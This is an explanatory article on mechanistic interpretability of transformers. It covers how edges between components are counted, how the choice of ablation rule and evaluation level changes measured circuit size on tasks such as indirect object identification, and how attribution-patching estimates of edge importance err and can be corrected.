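# How concentrated circuit importance is in transformer models: edge ablation and circuit localisation

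## Transformers as graphs of components and edges

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks compute their answers, often draw one as a graph. The nodes are the network's components, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that receives its output. To find out which edges matter for a task, researchers ablate them by replacing what they carry with something uninformative, then measure how much worse the model performs. If the model still performs well after losing nearly all of its edges, the few that remain form a circuit for the task. It is an open question how small circuits are and how much their apparent size depends on the way researchers measure it.

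### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Much circuit research uses OpenAI's GPT-2 small, released in 2019, which has 12 layers between the text and the logits.

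At each token position, GPT-2 small starts from an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its place in the text. Every layer adds to these numbers, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use to exchange information and that does no processing itself.

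Each layer begins with attention heads (12 in GPT-2 small), which run in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and gives each of those positions a weight based on the match. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information between token positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block follows the heads and is a small network that transforms the stream at each position separately.

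Elhage and colleagues showed that the output of an attention layer is a sum of separate contributions, one from each head. Most code stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, but splitting that matrix into one block per head and adding the results gives the same output. A graph can therefore treat each head as a separate component. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so its graph has 158 components: 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the embedding and the output.

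### One input, many terms

Since components only ever add to the stream, the input of any component is the sum of everything that came before it. Write $y_0$ for the embedding, $y_j$ for the output of component $j$, and $f_i$ for the computation that component $i$ performs. Then

$$h_i = y_0 + \sum_{j \text{ before } i} y_j, \qquad y_i = f_i(h_i).$$

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use this form to define an edge: the edge from $j$ to $i$ is the term $y_j$ in the input of $i$. To ablate it, one swaps that term for a replacement $\tilde{y}_j$:

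$$h_i' = h_i - y_j + \tilde{y}_j.$$

Every other term in the sum keeps its value, and every other component after $j$ still receives the original $y_j$. The model then recomputes $y_i$ and everything that depends on it, so the change at the output includes all the downstream effects of the swap.

An ordinary transformer stores only the running total, so it cannot give two components different versions of it. Bhaskar and colleagues instead keep a list of all earlier outputs and add up a separate total for each receiver, which uses more memory. The rebuilt model should behave like the original as long as no edge is missing. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, checked this on models from four families and found that the logits agreed to within 6 × 10⁻⁴.

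The terms are separate in the sum, but component $i$ does not process them independently. Layer normalisation rescales the stream by its own spread before it enters each component, so swapping one term slightly changes the scale of the others. The function $f_i$ is also nonlinear, so the effect of ablating two edges together need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

An edge in this graph is only a possible connection. It exists wherever one component comes before another, even ten layers apart, because what a component writes stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it. But a head in GPT-2 small writes to at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and a later head may read from different ones, so most edges could in principle carry nothing useful.

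### Counting the edges

The number of edges depends on how finely one draws the graph. Senthil Kumar uses a coarse version, in which all the heads of a layer share one attention input. The layers are numbered from 0 to 11. Before layer $\ell$, the embedding and the 12 heads and one MLP block of each earlier layer have written to the stream, so the attention input of layer $\ell$ has $1 + 13\ell$ incoming edges, or 870 over all layers. The MLP block also receives edges from the 12 heads in its own layer, which gives it $13(\ell + 1)$ incoming edges, or 1,014 over all layers. The output receives one edge from each of the 157 other components, which brings the total to 2,041.

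However, a head uses its input three times, for the query, the key and the value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) give each head a separate input for each of these. Each of the 870 attention edges then becomes 12 × 3 = 36 edges, and the total rises to 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491, of which 28,512 run from one head to another. In earlier work on automated circuit discovery, Arthur Conmy and colleagues treated the query, key and value as nodes with their own edges to the head's output. Li and Janson omit those edges as placeholders, since cutting one amounts to ablating the whole head.

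The graph can be made more detailed. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position and adds attention edges, which link a head at one position to the same head at later ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) splits the MLP blocks into single neurons and counts every pair of parts in which one could feed into the other.

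| Graph of GPT-2 small | Edges | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| One shared attention input per layer | 2,041 | 20 |
| Separate query, key and value inputs for every head | 32,491 | 325 |
| The same, with a node for every token position (average over sentences from one task) | about 593,000 | about 5,900 |
| Single neurons as nodes, without token positions | about 630 million | about 6.3 million |

Suppose a task needed only one head's contribution to the query of one later head. This would be 0.05% of the edges in the coarsest graph but 0.003% in the next. A claim that a task needs "1% of edges" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which graph was used.

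Comparisons between models need the same care, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Senthil Kumar's coarse graph of Qwen3-4B has 43,993 edges. Bhaskar and colleagues separate the query, key and value inputs and count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B. Haklay and colleagues count each token position separately, so they get about 25.7 million edges for Llama-3-8B, even though it is a smaller model than CodeLlama-13B.

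The edges are spread unevenly over the components. In the graph with 32,491 edges, a head in layer 0 has 409 outgoing edges, while a head in layer 11 has two, one to the MLP block after it and one to the output.

### A task to measure on

To say that an edge matters, a researcher needs a task and a score. This literature repeatedly uses indirect object identification (IOI), which asks the model to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the task with 15 sentence templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, all of them single tokens. Either name can come first. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives some practical reasons why researchers still use IOI: the one-token answer is easy to score, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there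 is plenty of earlier work to compare with.

The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, because the softmax divides both by the same total. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". But the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, and much of the rest went to words that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those words, so it measures how well the model tells the two people apart rather than how well it completes the sentence.

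The replacement value $\tilde{y}_j$ usually comes from a second, corrupted prompt. This prompt has the same form as the clean prompt, which is the sentence under study, but a different correct answer. The two prompts align token for token, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. In interchange ablation, the researcher runs the model on both prompts and replaces the edge's value on the clean prompt with its value on the corrupted one. Researchers also use zeros or averages as replacement values.

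Papers corrupt IOI prompts in different ways, and the choice can affect which edges look important. In Li and Janson's example, Alice, Bob and Alice become Charlie, David and Charlie, so the right answer changes from Bob to David. Senthil Kumar keeps the first clause and replaces only the giver with a third name. Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names, which departs slightly from the definition because no answer is then correct. Their version also removes the fact that the first-named person appears twice, which Li and Janson's version keeps. An edge that carried only this fact would look important under Wang and colleagues' corruption but not under Li and Janson's.

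### Twenty-six heads, found by hand

Elhage and colleagues developed their account of the residual stream on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues applied the approach to a real language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit study among those that extended circuit research to language models.

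Wang and colleagues started at the output of GPT-2 small and worked backwards, looking at each step for earlier heads that acted directly on the parts they had already found. They used path patching, which replaces one head's output with its value on the corrupted prompt, but only along the direct route to the chosen receivers. They held the other heads at their clean values while computing the receivers' inputs. A direct route could pass through MLP blocks, so one connection in their circuit can include several edges of the graphs above, where MLP blocks are components too.

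They found 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from 0.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
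| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to produce the same repeat signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

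Together, the main groups find the name that occurs twice, rule it out and output the other one. Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1%, counting each head at each token position as a separate unit, but it includes 18% of the model's 144 heads. Both figures exclude the MLP blocks, which they kept in place. When they removed every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

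### From heads to edges

Ablating a whole head removes its output from every later component at once. For head 3.0, this means removing 298 edges in the graph with 32,491. Those edges can have opposing effects. Wang and colleagues found that heads 0.1 and 3.0 affect the S-inhibition heads through both their values and their keys, and that the two effects on the logit difference have opposite signs. Removing the head shows only the net effect, whereas removing individual edges can separate the two. Barez and colleagues note that patching single edges locates causes more finely than patching components does. The theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction (2023)* classes path patching as an intervention on the connections between variables rather than on the variables themselves.

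In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any chosen set of paths, where a path is a chain of edges. They also cite a 2016 finding that, in residual networks generally, a few fairly short paths often account for most of the effect. This is a reason to expect concentration in transformers, but it is far from a measurement of it.

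The IOI circuit does not provide the measurement either. Its 26 heads have 885 possible edges among them in the graph with separate query, key and value inputs, and a list of heads does not show which of those edges contribute to the task. The question is therefore how many of a model's thousands of edges a task depends on, and "depends on" can mean two things. A set of edges is sufficient if the model still does the task when all other edges are ablated, and necessary if ablating the set breaks the task in an otherwise intact model. The two criteria can give different results even for heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference. But when they ablated all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

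## What is put in place of a removed edge

A test of sufficiency ablates every edge outside the chosen set, so its result depends on what those edges carry afterwards. Senthil Kumar puts a gate $z_{wr}$ on each edge, which is 1 if the edge from component $w$ to component $r$ stays and 0 if it goes. The input of $r$ is then

$$x_r = \sum_{w \text{ before } r} \left[ z_{wr}\, a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\, \tilde{a}_w \right],$$

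where $a_w$ is what $w$ contributes on the clean prompt and $\tilde{a}_w$ is its replacement. With every gate at 1, this is the ordinary residual stream. A circuit is a setting of the gates, and the formula works with any replacement. Most researchers use one of four.

### Four replacement values

| Rule | Replacement $\tilde{a}_w$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[a_w(x')]$ |
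| Interchange ablation | $a_w(\tilde{x})$ |
| Optimal ablation | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, L(M_{w \leftarrow a}(x),\, M(x))$ |

Here $a_w(x)$ is the contribution of $w$ on prompt $x$, $D$ is a set of prompts and $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted partner of $x$. $M$ is the full model, $M_{w \leftarrow a}$ is the model with the contribution of $w$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart two outputs are.

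Zero ablation needs no second prompt and no data. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. For example, a head may add nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every input, in which case all later components were trained with that vector present.

Researchers using mean ablation must choose what to average over. Wang and colleagues averaged over their corrupted IOI sentences separately at each token position. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead pools all positions into one average, which also removes information about a token's position in the sentence.

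Many papers call interchange ablation "resample ablation", but Li and Janson use that term for substituting a value from a random prompt of the same task, and call the paired version "counterfactual ablation".

The rules differ most in how they treat information that prompts share. Closing an edge changes the receiver's input by $\tilde{a}_w - a_w$. Suppose $a_w(x) = s + d(x)$, where $s$ is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts and $d$ differs. Interchange ablation changes the input by $d(\tilde{x}) - d(x)$, because $s$ cancels. Zero ablation changes it by $-s - d(x)$, so it removes the shared part too. Mean ablation over the task's prompts keeps whatever all of them share. In IOI, the shared part could include the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name should come next.

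### The rule is part of the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argued that asking for the best circuit for a set of prompts makes no sense without naming the ablation rule. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

A clear example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position of a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The attention head in the second layer uses its edge from the input only to get each token's position. The positions are the same in every string, so interchange ablation of this edge changes nothing, which implies that the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the position information, which implies that it does.

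Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms against a correct answer that included this edge, although all three used interchange ablation, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues applied the algorithms to edges and scored them against the circuit that interchange ablation requires. All three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

The same choice comes up in IOI. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines whether the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only cover picking the right name when the next word should be a name.

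With interchange ablation, the corrupted prompt narrows the task further. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the corrupted prompt replaces one name with a random one, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random name. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of corrupting the input of a protein model that detects repeated sequences. The choice of corruption affected the size of the circuits more than their mechanism.

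A corrupted prompt can also push the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that a Pythia model uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced everything in the model with averages, it got about a third of the answers right, which is what guessing would achieve. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right, because those values carried evidence for the other sport. A low score under interchange ablation can therefore mean that the circuit lacks the right information, or that it has it but the replacement values outweigh it.

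### How much the results change

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, on GPT-2 small for the IOI task under two rules. ACDC goes through the model's edges and drops each one whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold, which Chen, Jin and colleagues kept at 0.00398 for both rules. They averaged the results over several runs.

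| Rule | Edges kept | Share of all edges | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 353.4 | 1.09% | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,194.7 | 6.76% | 87.50% |

Zero ablation left six times as many edges in the circuit, with slightly lower accuracy. Some of the extra edges presumably carry information that all IOI sentences share. Others may have survived only because a zero disturbs the receiving component more than a realistic value does, which makes any edge less likely to fall below the threshold. The comparison can't distinguish between the two causes.

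The replacement rule also matters when the circuit is already fixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC with interchange ablation to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their word-copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target next.

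Under interchange ablation, the circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy in the four larger models and 42% in the smallest, which is poor at the task anyway. When position-wise means over the corrupted prompts replaced the missing edges, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the five models. When zeros replaced them, accuracy fell below 0.5% in the three largest.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this collapse to activations leaving their normal range, since the test zeroes between 71% and 95% of the edges. Layer normalisation could make this worse by scaling the surviving terms to sizes that never occurred in training. But ACDC selected these circuits under interchange ablation, which gives no reason to keep edges that carry only shared information, so the circuits may have failed partly because those edges were missing.

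The choice of replacement also matters when single heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports how well ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone identifies the backup heads in the IOI circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 when the removed head was replaced with zeros, 0.691 with randomly drawn activations and 0.753 with means.

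### Keeping edges or keeping sources

Researchers also have to decide which edges carry clean values when they evaluate a circuit. In edge-level evaluation, only the chosen edges do. In source-level evaluation, a component with at least one chosen outgoing edge keeps all of its outgoing edges, so if the gate $z_{wr} = 1$ for one receiver $r$, it becomes 1 for every receiver of $w$. A circuit that lists one of the 409 outgoing edges of a layer-0 head in GPT-2 small therefore also keeps the other 408 under source-level evaluation.

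According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate at the level of sources or whole components. To see how much difference this makes, they took the edges that ACDC had selected in all five versions of the copying task, which differed in how common the words were. They tested this shared core at both levels under interchange ablation.

| Model | Full circuits, edge-level | Shared core, edge-level | Shared core, source-level | Gap for the core (points) |
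|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% | 22 |
| Pythia-160m | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% | 34 |
| Pythia-410m | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% | 48 |
| Pythia-1b | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% | 57 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% | 85 |

In Pythia-1.4b, source-level evaluation makes a set of edges that mostly fails look nearly perfect. In all five models, the core scores higher at source level than the full circuits do at edge level, although it has fewer chosen edges. The 85-point gap was measured on this deliberately incomplete core. A full circuit that already scores 88% at edge level can gain at most 12 points.

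Source-level evaluation can lower the score as well as raise it. Miller and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit by ablating either the heads or the edges outside it, and the edge-level scores were substantially higher. With the circuit's own token positions, the median edge-level score was well over 100% of the full model's logit difference. One possible reason is that keeping all of a chosen head's edges can reduce the logit difference. For example, cutting some connections of the negative name movers would raise it above its normal value. Miller and colleagues conclude that if a circuit is a set of edges, researchers should test it by ablating edges.

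The direction of the test matters for a similar reason. Some researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore clean values in the circuit's components to see whether the right answer comes back. Miller and colleagues note that the clean signal can then travel along edges outside the circuit. Running the clean prompt with corrupted values on all those edges confines the clean signal to the circuit.

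### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well a model could have done without a given component. They argue that a replacement value can harm the model in two ways, and that only the first shows the component was important. It can delete information about the prompt that later components need. It can also "spoof" later components by inserting false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

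They therefore replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. No formula gives this constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. When they ablate edges, they give each sending component one constant, which all its ablated edges carry.

The constant has a simple guarantee. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component's output is fixed at $a$. Zero ablation, mean ablation and values from random prompts all choose a replacement $A$ without regard to the current prompt. Their loss is therefore an average of values of $g$, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

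$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \;\geq\; \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

None of these methods gives later components any information about the current prompt. Li and Janson infer that any loss above $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ comes from spoofing.

By this reasoning, most of the damage in earlier measurements was spoofing. For the median head or MLP block on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of that under zero ablation, 18% of that with random prompts, 33% of that under mean ablation and 89% of that under interchange ablation. Optimal and interchange ablation therefore nearly agree on single components, but they differ more when thousands of edges are removed. Li and Janson searched for the best 1,000-edge IOI circuits under each rule and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuits' output probabilities and the full model's. With optimal ablation, the divergence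 was 32% lower than with interchange ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with random prompts.

Li and Janson also use the hand-made IOI circuit as a check. Under the other rules, their search found circuits with fewer edges and 84% to 85% less divergence than the hand-made one, which would suggest that the researchers who made it had missed most of what matters. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. If one trusts the hand-made circuit, this result favours optimal ablation.

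The proof doesn't cover interchange ablation, whose replacement depends on the prompt. Li and Janson consider this dependence a weakness. The corrupted prompt shares most of its tokens with the clean one, so its activations may contain useful information. Designing the prompt pairs also requires human judgement, and some tasks may have no suitable pairs.

But optimal ablation has its own weaknesses. Gradient descent fits the constants to the task, so they can supply any information that all the task's prompts share, such as that a name comes next. They may also be values that the component never produces. The best constants depend on which other edges are removed, so ACDC would have to refit them for every edge it considers, which Li and Janson call intractable.

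### Can a circuit work alone?

The main argument for interchange ablation is that, as Mueller and colleagues put it, the method only sets components to values they would actually take on some input. Senthil Kumar uses it for this reason. If he zeroed an edge instead and performance fell, he couldn't tell whether the edge mattered or the receiving component had got an input unlike any it was trained on.

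Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, think this realism makes the test too easy. For each edge in GPT-2 small, they measured the cosine similarity between its values before and after ablation, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. On IOI, the average was 0.996 for interchange ablation and 0.943 for mean ablation, compared with 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that supposedly removed edges may still pass on a lot of information about the task, and that a circuit should have to work when all other edges are set to zero.

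Chen and colleagues took an IOI circuit that ACDC had found, with 2.45% of the edges, and zeroed the rest. The circuit chose the right name 51.6% of the time, close to chance. Their own method, DiscoGP, uses zero ablation from the start of its search, and it found a circuit with 2.97% of the edges that was right every time. ACDC's circuit for a grammatical agreement task did better than its IOI circuit, keeping 85.2% accuracy. Chen and colleagues use the word "sheaf" for a set of edges that can do the task with all other edges zeroed.

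An average similarity of 0.996 doesn't show that the ablated edges reveal the answer. GPT-2 only attends backwards, so the clean and corrupted runs are identical at every position before the first changed word. Interchange ablation is also meant to leave shared information in place, and the small remaining difference may be all that separates "Mary" from "John".

The 51.6% is more informative because it shows that the ACDC circuit depended on what the other edges were still supplying, so 2.45% of the edges do not perform IOI by themselves. It doesn't show that ACDC chose the wrong edges for the question it was given. When Chen and colleagues ran ACDC under zero ablation, it found circuits with 87.5% accuracy, but those circuits had many more edges.

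DiscoGP's result also weakens the objection that zeros break the model, since GPT-2 small did IOI perfectly with 97% of its edges zeroed. However, DiscoGP trained its choice of edges to work under these conditions. It may have found edges that can do the task when most others are zeroed, and these might not be the edges that contribute most in the intact model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to low-resource languages, reports a related problem. In Llama-3B, a comparison set of heads kept more accuracy than the identified circuit on several languages when zeros replaced all other heads. Yet removing that set from the full model did much less damage than removing the circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have helped by removing interference.

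*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than interchange ablation, but concedes that it falls short of the strictest tests. The mean values still carry information common to the prompts, so a circuit that passes has not done the task alone.

Zero ablation is the most direct test of the literal claim that a few edges are enough by themselves. A circuit that passes can do the task without the other edges, but one that fails may lack something the task needs, or the zeros may have disrupted components that would otherwise have worked. Interchange ablation is better suited to the narrower question of which edges carry the difference between two prompts. Circuits found this way are usually smaller because they leave out whatever the prompts have in common.

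## Scoring edges one at a time

An ablation rule sets the value a removed edge carries, but a researcher still has to decide which edges to remove. Even GPT-2 small's graph has 32,491 edges, which form far too many subsets to test. The simplest way to narrow the search is to score each edge separately and keep the highest-scoring ones.

### Exact edge patching

The most direct score is the damage from ablating one edge and nothing else. Let $m$ be the performance measure, usually the logit difference, and treat it as a function of $h_i$, the input of the receiving component $i$. If $y_j$ is what the sender $j$ contributes on the clean prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its replacement, then

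$$I_{ji} = m(h_i) - m(h_i - y_j + \tilde{y}_j).$$

With this sign, a positive score means that the edge helps performance. Many papers use the opposite sign.

This method, exact edge patching, involves no approximation, but it needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model) for every edge on every prompt. For GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, that is about 3.2 million passes. Larger models have more edges and need more compute for each pass. CodeLlama-13B has about 120 times as many edges as GPT-2 small and about 100 times as many parameters, so scoring its edges on one prompt takes roughly 12,000 times as much compute.

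In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) found that the exact method needed too much compute even for GPT-2 small, so they ran it only on the docstring task, in which a much smaller model completes the documentation of Python functions.

### A linear estimate

Syed and colleagues proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates every score from the slope of $m$ on the clean run. For a small change $d$ in the receiver's input, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

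$$m(h_i + d) \approx m(h_i) + d^\top \nabla_{h_i} m,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_{h_i} m$ lists how fast performance changes with each number in $h_i$. Ablating the edge changes the input by $d = \tilde{y}_j - y_j$. Substituting this into the definition of $I_{ji}$ gives the EAP score:

$$\hat{I}_{ji} = (y_j - \tilde{y}_j)^\top \nabla_{h_i} m.$$

The method takes little compute because the first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver. One forward pass on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt give all the differences, and one backward pass, as used in training, gives all the gradients. GPT-2 small has 157 components that write to the residual stream and 445 inputs that read from it. Each of the 32,491 edge scores is the dot product of one difference and one gradient, summed over token positions. For 100 prompt pairs, EAP needs 300 passes instead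 of 3.2 million.

EAP needs a performance measure with a nonzero gradient on the clean run. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model's output is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and every edge would get an EAP score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore use measures such as the logit difference.

They checked the estimates against exact scores on the docstring task and found weak agreement ($R^2$ = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so they conclude that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two. But the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is about 0.52, so the exact and estimated scores must have almost equal standard deviations. The low slope therefore reflects scatter more than a uniform doubling, although EAP greatly overestimates the effects of some individual edges.

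Despite these errors, EAP recovered the hand-made circuits for IOI and for a date task better than ACDC did. Inaccurate scores can still be useful if they rank the important edges near the top. On IOI, the EAP scores of edges in the hand-made circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, versus 0.008 for all other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

### When the gradient is flat

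The slope on the clean run can be misleading when a component receives a stronger signal than it needs, a problem known as saturation. Suppose performance is $\min(s, 1)$, where $s$ is the strength of a signal that one edge supplies, with $s = 3$ on the clean run and $s = 0$ when the edge is corrupted. Ablating the edge lowers performance from 1 to 0, so its exact score is 1. But the curve is flat at $s = 3$, so EAP multiplies the change of 3 by a slope of 0 and estimates a score of 0.

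*EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, replaces the single slope with an average of slopes at several points between the corrupted and clean runs:

$$\hat{I}^{\,\text{IG}}_{ji} = (y_j - \tilde{y}_j)^\top \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{h_i} m \Big|_{k/n}.$$

Here $k/n$ is the fraction of the way from corrupted to clean, and $n$ is usually about five. In the example, the slope is 1 while $s$ is below 1 and 0 afterwards, so the exact average over the path is 1/3. Multiplying by the change of 3 gives the correct answer. With only a few points, the result depends on where they fall.

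| Where the slope is measured | Average slope | Predicted damage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run only, $s = 3$ (EAP) | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run only, $s = 0$ | 1 | 3 |
| The whole path from 0 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Five midpoints: 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1, 2.7 | 2/5 | 1.2 |
| Five points at $k/5$: 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 | 1/5 | 0.6 |

The last row uses the spacing in the EAP-IG formula. It underestimates the damage by 40%, but it still detects the edge, which EAP misses.

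In a real model, researchers also have to choose which values to mix along the path. The input variant of EAP-IG mixes the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, runs the whole model on each mixture and records the gradient at every receiver, so the same five mixtures can be used to score every edge. The activation variant keeps the clean prompt and mixes the clean and corrupted values of one component's output, so it needs separate runs for different components.

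Neither variant gives the exact score of an edge, even with many steps. The input variant also partly corrupts every other component, and its mixed embeddings don't correspond to real words. The activation variant changes all of a component's outgoing edges together, so the path average converges to the effect of ablating the whole component. Changing only the one edge would converge to its exact score, but it would take a forward and backward pass at every step, whereas ablating the edge takes a single forward pass.

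Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten language tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They also compared circuits by the scores of their edges, but nearly all the circuits looked alike. They suspect the scores were poor estimates, since EAP and EAP-IG rank edges more accurately than they estimate the size of each edge's effect. So if the top 1% of edges held 90% of the total EAP-IG score, those edges would not necessarily account for 90% of the performance.

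### Correcting for curvature

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined where the errors come from. They worked with attribution patching, the same linear estimate applied to whole components rather than edges. If a component's output $a$ changes by $\delta$, then

$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) = \nabla m^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{smaller terms}.$$

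Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so the second term is the largest part of the error when $\delta$ is small. The matrix $H$ in that term contains the second derivatives of $m$, which describe how the slope changes.

Earlier attempts at a correction used the curvature of the ablated component's own response. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between this local curvature and the curvature of the whole network, which was 2 to 66 times larger. Correcting neuron scores with the local curvature produced errors above 750%. The error arises mainly in the layers after the ablated component, as they respond to the change.

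Their correction adds the second term, which a second backward pass can compute without writing out $H$. They also tried splitting the change into five steps and correcting each step. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the factual tasks, the model recalls a fact, and the corrupted prompt contains a random token.

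| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Ten-step path average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

On IOI in GPT-2 small, five steps removed most of the error. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, because $\delta$ was so large that the usually small terms became significant. Zhang and Wang report a one-step improvement of 72–90% for attention heads, but only one of the 14 model-task pairs in their main comparison improved that much.

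The error on the factual tasks is harder to explain. Averaging the slope along a single component's path must approach the exact effect as the steps get finer, yet ten steps left an error of about 41% in Gemma-2-2B. Performance may change abruptly somewhere along the path, or the error may have another source.

The correction can raise the rank of a component that attribution patching underestimates. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, one of the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, ranks 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the second term to the first to flag components whose estimates may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but 64% of the flagged components were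 false alarms.

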